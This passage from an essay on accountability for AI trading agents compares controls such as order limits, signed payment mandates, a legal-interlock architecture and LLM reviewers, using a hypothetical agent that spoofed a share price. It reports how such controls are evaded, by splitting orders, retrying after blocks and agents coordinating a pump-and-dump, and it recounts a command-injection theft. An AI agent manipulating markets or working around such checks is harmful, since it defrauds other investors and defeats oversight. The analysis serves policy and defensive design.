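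Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, report more encouraging results from a simulated market. They described the market and its surveillance rules to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and asked it for profitable orders that would escape detection. It refused in all 240 rounds, explaining that the task amounted to designing a spoofing scheme.

The same model did less well at the ordinary task of offering to buy and sell the same asset. With no other controls, it traded with its own earlier orders in 10 of 30 sessions. Such trades can make a market look busier than it is, though nothing indicates that the model meant to mislead anyone. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 sessions in 30. A smaller model, Haiku 5.5, rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, whose only effect was to make it trade less overall.

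The model seems better at detecting requests to manipulate the market than suspicious patterns in its own orders. Nobody asked Dana's agent to manipulate the market, so the refusals are weak evidence of how a law-following model would have behaved in its place.

### Making the agent count harm to others

An agent that maximises profit counts only its owner's money. Its builder could have it subtract other people's losses from that profit. In Dana's case, the agent would have compared her $11,000 gain with the $385,000 that buyers overpaid, and rejected the scheme. But it would first have had to predict how many people would buy and what they would have paid without the deception.

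*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) also shows how an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to exploit its effect on prices. The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from the price changes its own trades caused. The paper recommends designing rewards carefully and adding regulatory safeguards.

Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, work out what the right charge would be when several traders follow the same signal. Each trader's buying makes the trade less profitable for everyone, but a trader who cares only about their own profit ignores the cost to the others. The remedy is a toll:

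toll = cost of crowding per unit × the trader's own position × everyone else's combined position

In the paper's example, ten traders each take a position of 0.476 without the toll and 0.333 with it, in arbitrary units. The cost of crowding is 0.1 per unit, and the other nine traders' positions total about 3, so each trader pays a toll of 0.1 × 0.333 × 3, or about 0.1. A trader pays no toll if nobody else makes the same trade.

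The "social" optimum in this model counts only the ten traders and leaves out the people who sell to them, who get a better price when the ten compete. Ten traders who hold back to avoid moving the price behave much like the colluding programs in Dou and colleagues' experiment. The toll is easier to justify where crowding leads to forced sales and a crash, which the model also allows for.

Setting the toll also requires data on other traders' positions, which a single agent does not have. Benhamou and colleagues therefore tested a rough substitute that uses only public prices and avoids the assets that have recently moved most closely with the rest. In 760 weeks of data on ten funds, it reduced the strategy's largest peak-to-trough loss from 23.6% to 14.1%. This improvement, which could be due to chance, protected the investor using the strategy. The test did not measure effects on anyone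 else.

### Limits outside the model

A broker or wallet provider can enforce limits in ordinary code that checks each order and refuses any that breaks a rule, so the limits hold even if someone has deceived the model. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of ether after a command injection attack, in which the attacker slips instructions into what the agent reads. A cap on each payment would have limited that loss.

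Spending limits give much less protection to people on the other side of a trade. Suppose the broker had let Dana's agent put only 20% of her money into any one company's shares. It could have bought 2,500 shares for $10,000, and her gain would have been $2,750 instead of $11,000. But if the posts and cancelled orders had still pushed the price to $5.10, the other investors could have lost the same $420,000. The agent would also have had $40,000 left to back deceptive orders, unless the limit counted open orders as well as shares it already held.

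Nandi and colleagues tested limits on an agent's orders. One control rejects any order larger than twice the quantity that other traders usually have waiting at the best price. Because an agent can split a large order into small ones, a stricter version applies the limit to the total of the agent's open orders on the same side of the market. Both versions also stop the agent from trading with itself, and can block new orders if it has placed at least 20 orders in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them.

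Across 1,680 simulated sessions, the controls eliminated every alert for suspicious conduct. They also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, mainly because of a rule against spreading its orders over more than two prices.

The absence of alerts is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the alerts in sessions without controls were for self-trading, which the controls block before the alarm can detect it. When Nandi and colleagues had a program search for weaknesses, it found ways to split orders that the surveillance rules missed. A detector trained on trading data caught all 2,400 of these sessions, but it also flagged 15% of a large trader's legitimate sessions.

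### Signed permission

A limit set by one broker is of little use to a shop or exchange that doesn't know the agent. Such a business needs proof of what the agent's owner allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this proof through "mandates", digital documents that a person or agent signs with a private key.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and will not be present when they go on sale. The purchase works like this:

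1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that state what it may buy and how much it may spend. The customer approves and signs them on a screen that must run ordinary code, not a language model.
2. When the agent finds tickets, the seller signs the details of the sale. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, with a key that the open mandates identify as its own.
3. The seller checks the tickets against the customer's conditions, and the company that holds the card details checks the payment. Both must do so in ordinary code.
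4. The seller and the payment company issue signed receipts.

If the agent tried to spend $1,200, the payment company would refuse. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts would show what the customer had authorised. AP2 leaves others to decide who bears the loss and how long to keep the evidence.

*SoK*, a survey of security in agent payments by Mao, Wang and colleagues, described AP2 in early 2026 as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards, is now developing AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 is for defining permission and Verifiable Intent is for proving it.

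AP2 is designed for purchases, but anyone can add a new kind of condition if they supply a procedure for checking it. "No more than $10,000 in one share" is easy to check, but nobody has a procedure for checking "do not mislead other investors". Mandates also protect mainly the customer and the companies that deal with the agent. As with the mandates proposed in the Mills Review, an AP2 mandate that set only a budget and a list of permitted shares would not have stopped Dana's agent.

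### Checking legal terms before each action

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, is designed to check more than spending. It builds on the register described earlier, which links each agent to a legal person. That person signs contracts or policies written both in ordinary language and in clauses that software can evaluate. Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock confirms that the agent is the registered one and compares the proposed action with those terms. If the verdict is "deny", the action does not go ahead. The system records every verdict.

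Some clauses, such as a maximum order size, are simple calculations. Others, such as a ban on misleading statements, require software that can interpret language. A clause can also incorporate the legislation and court decisions that apply at the time. The part of the system that learns from experience may tighten the limits on its own, but only the responsible person can loosen them.

In AULA, when an agent creates another agent, the new one receives a credential that can give it less authority than its creator has, but never more. The new agent's actions remain attributable to the same legal person as its creator's, even after it ceases to exist, so a company could not avoid responsibility by giving the work to a short-lived agent.

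This is the most complete of the five designs, but it is also the least tested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. A clause against misleading statements leaves the hardest judgement, whether a statement is misleading, to other software that can also be wrong. The central record omits the business content of an exchange, so an investigator would still have to get the text of a post elsewhere.

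### How the mechanisms score

| Mechanism | Names a person who answers | Limits action beforehand | Produces evidence by default | Deployer cannot quietly remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following model | No | Yes, if the model recognises the problem | No, unless someone logs its refusals | Partly. Dana cannot retrain a hosted model, but she can switch to another |
| Objective that counts harm | No | Partly, because it discourages harm without forbidding it | No | No, if the deployer writes the objective |
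| Limits in the account or wallet | Partly. A broker knows its customer, but a crypto wallet may have no known owner | Yes, for anything the code can measure | Partly. The provider can log rejected orders | Yes, if the provider sets them |
| Signed mandates | Partly. They identify who gave permission, not who pays for harm | Yes, for purchases and payments | Yes | Yes, if sellers and payment firms insist on them |
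| AULA | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes | Only if other firms refuse unregistered agents |

Someone else controls the mechanisms that Dana could not easily remove. Only the agent's training and objective might have changed its plan, but neither by itself identifies who is responsible or leaves a record. A designer would therefore have to combine several mechanisms.

### One order through all the controls

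Suppose Dana's agent had all five. It has bought its 10,000 shares, the price has reached $4.50, and it is about to place an order for another 2,000 shares, worth $9,000, that it plans to cancel. Other traders usually have 600 shares waiting at the best price.

| Control | What it checks | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following model | Whether the plan is legal | Stopped, if the model recognises the plan as spoofing |
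| Objective that counts harm | Profit minus other people's losses | Probably missed, because the agent cannot predict those losses |
| Signed mandate | Budget and permitted shares | Allowed, because Dana permitted any US share |
| AULA | The legal terms Dana accepted | Allowed by a clause on size. Stopped by a clause on misleading orders only if the software knows about the posts or earlier cancellations |
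| Limit on order size | Twice the 600 shares usually waiting | Stopped, because 2,000 is more than 1,200 |

Only the size limit is certain to stop this order, and the agent could try again with 1,000 shares. That order would pass, and it would more than double the number of shares that buyers appear to want at that price. The agent could then cancel it, because the controls always allow cancellations. The rule on frequent cancellations would not apply until the agent had placed 20 orders.

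No limit on orders would stop the posts. The model would have to refuse to write them, or AULA would have to cover the social media tool as well as the brokerage account.

### What happens when a control sees one request at a time

*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su et al., 2026) tested this kind of screening on a simulated crypto exchange. Ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could trade, send messages and launch their own tokens. The researchers gave some of them dishonest roles. One had to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and then sell. Because these roles were assigned, the experiment tested how well the screening worked, not whether agents would invent such a scheme.

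In four of the eight runs, a language model reviewed each financial request and allowed it, flagged it or blocked it. A flag left a warning in the record but did not stop the request. The reviewer saw some of the requesting agent's earlier messages but none from other agents. It classified 2,878 of the 5,435 requests as suspect and blocked 503 (17.5%) of those.

| Suspected conduct | Suspect requests | Blocked |
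|---|---|---|
| Pump and dump | 452 | 207 (45.8%) |
| Exploiting a token's thin market | 509 | 138 (27.1%) |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 (11.2%) |
| Trades that only simulate activity | 745 | 30 (4.0%) |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0 |

In one run, an agent called GoldenWhale launched a token named MOON and privately asked another agent, CryptoGuru, to create "community momentum". CryptoGuru told the market that the price could rise three- to fivefold, and a small investor, HappyTrader, bought. The reviewer blocked both promoters' first attempts to sell. Much later, it blocked GoldenWhale four more times, then flagged the next request without blocking it. By the end of that round, GoldenWhale's 35 million tokens were gone and its cash had risen by about $17,000.

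The same reviewer labelled requests as suspect, so these percentages do not measure how much manipulation it caught. It failed partly because it was too lenient, letting through most of the requests it had labelled suspect. But blocking every suspect request would have stopped 53% of all requests, which no real exchange could accept.

The screening may still have helped. In the runs with a rising market, GoldenWhale's score grew by 5% and 9% with screening, compared with 28% and 65% without. Li and colleagues do not treat this as proof because there were only two runs of each kind. They also did not establish that anyone lost money in the MOON episode. HappyTrader seems to have recovered what it spent by selling half its tokens early.

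The clearest flaw was that the reviewer treated each retry as a new case. Li and colleagues suggest that a blocked request should count against later requests, including those from other agents in the same scheme. A broker could do this for its own customers, but it would need to see the agents' messages to spot a plan like this one early.

### The case for design

Software controls act as fast as the agent, whereas Knight Capital's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. Design also makes evidence easier to obtain, because a signed mandate establishes what Dana allowed, so nobody has to reconstruct it.

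O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that an agent that simply does what its user wants lacks many of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison or a ruined reputation. The user may not deserve the full penalty either, if the agent behaved much worse than she did. This describes Dana well, so the threat of punishment does less to deter this kind of harm.

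Some workshop participants doubted that insurance would fill the gap, because cyber insurance does not seem to have made companies more secure. Others expected liability to give private companies enough incentive. Most accepted that the case for designing AI agents to follow the law is stronger when governments use them, because officials are often protected from lawsuits.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites O'Keefe and colleagues' point that agency law assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty helps prevent their employers from profiting by pushing harm onto others. An employee who refused to spoof would have protected the investors even if Dana had not been watching. Software has no such duty, so a developer has to build that refusal into it.

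Good controls could also make agents more useful. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that the economic value of agents depends on how many tasks people can safely delegate to them, rather than how much freedom they have. This is persuasive for payments, where the owner bears most of the loss from a mistake. In Dana's case, however, delegation was safe for the owner but put everyone else at risk.

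### The case against

Many legal standards depend on context. "Reasonable care", for example, means different things in different occupations. Models may be better at such judgements than critics expect. The workshop report describes research in which people judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost, and language models did the same. But agreement with ordinary people in a survey is limited evidence that models are reliable enough for software that might block thousands of trades a day.

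Strict automatic enforcement can also make rules harsher than legislators intended, because software can block every minor breach, while regulators rarely pursue them all. It seems best to have software block what it can measure, such as order size, and to send questions of interpretation to a person unless the evidence is strong. That would be slower, but an honest trader would have someone to appeal to.

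Another objection is that agents can harm a market without any of them breaking the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not be enough when an action is harmless from one person but damaging from many fast agents. If 20,000 agents sell the same share on the same news, following the law would not require any of them to refuse the order. A fee on crowded trades could help, but setting it would require knowing everyone's positions. An exchange can pause trading without that information, so this problem is better handled by the exchange than in each agent's design.

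Deployers may also prefer agents without controls, especially if the controls reduce profit. Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people are more likely to behave unethically when they act through an agent. The best solution is to have the intermediaries that an agent must use enforce the controls. Every order for a US share reaches the exchange through a broker, so brokers can refuse agents that lack a verified owner or a required limit. This works less well for crypto, where an agent with its own key can trade without a broker.

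The remaining danger is that companies could use controls as a formal defence. The company that built Dana's agent could produce a certificate, a signed mandate and a log with no alerts, and argue that it had done everything required. One proposal in the workshop report would lower the standard of care for developers when the AI behaved reasonably. That could reward careful design, but it would also give companies a reason to choose tests their agents were sure to pass.

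O'Keefe and colleagues intend law-following design to complement liability, not replace it. Courts could respect that intention by treating a control as evidence of care only for the kind of harm it could prevent. A limit on order size would then help the builder defend against a claim about very large orders, but not against the investors' complaint that the builder gave a trading agent a social media account and never tested what it would post.
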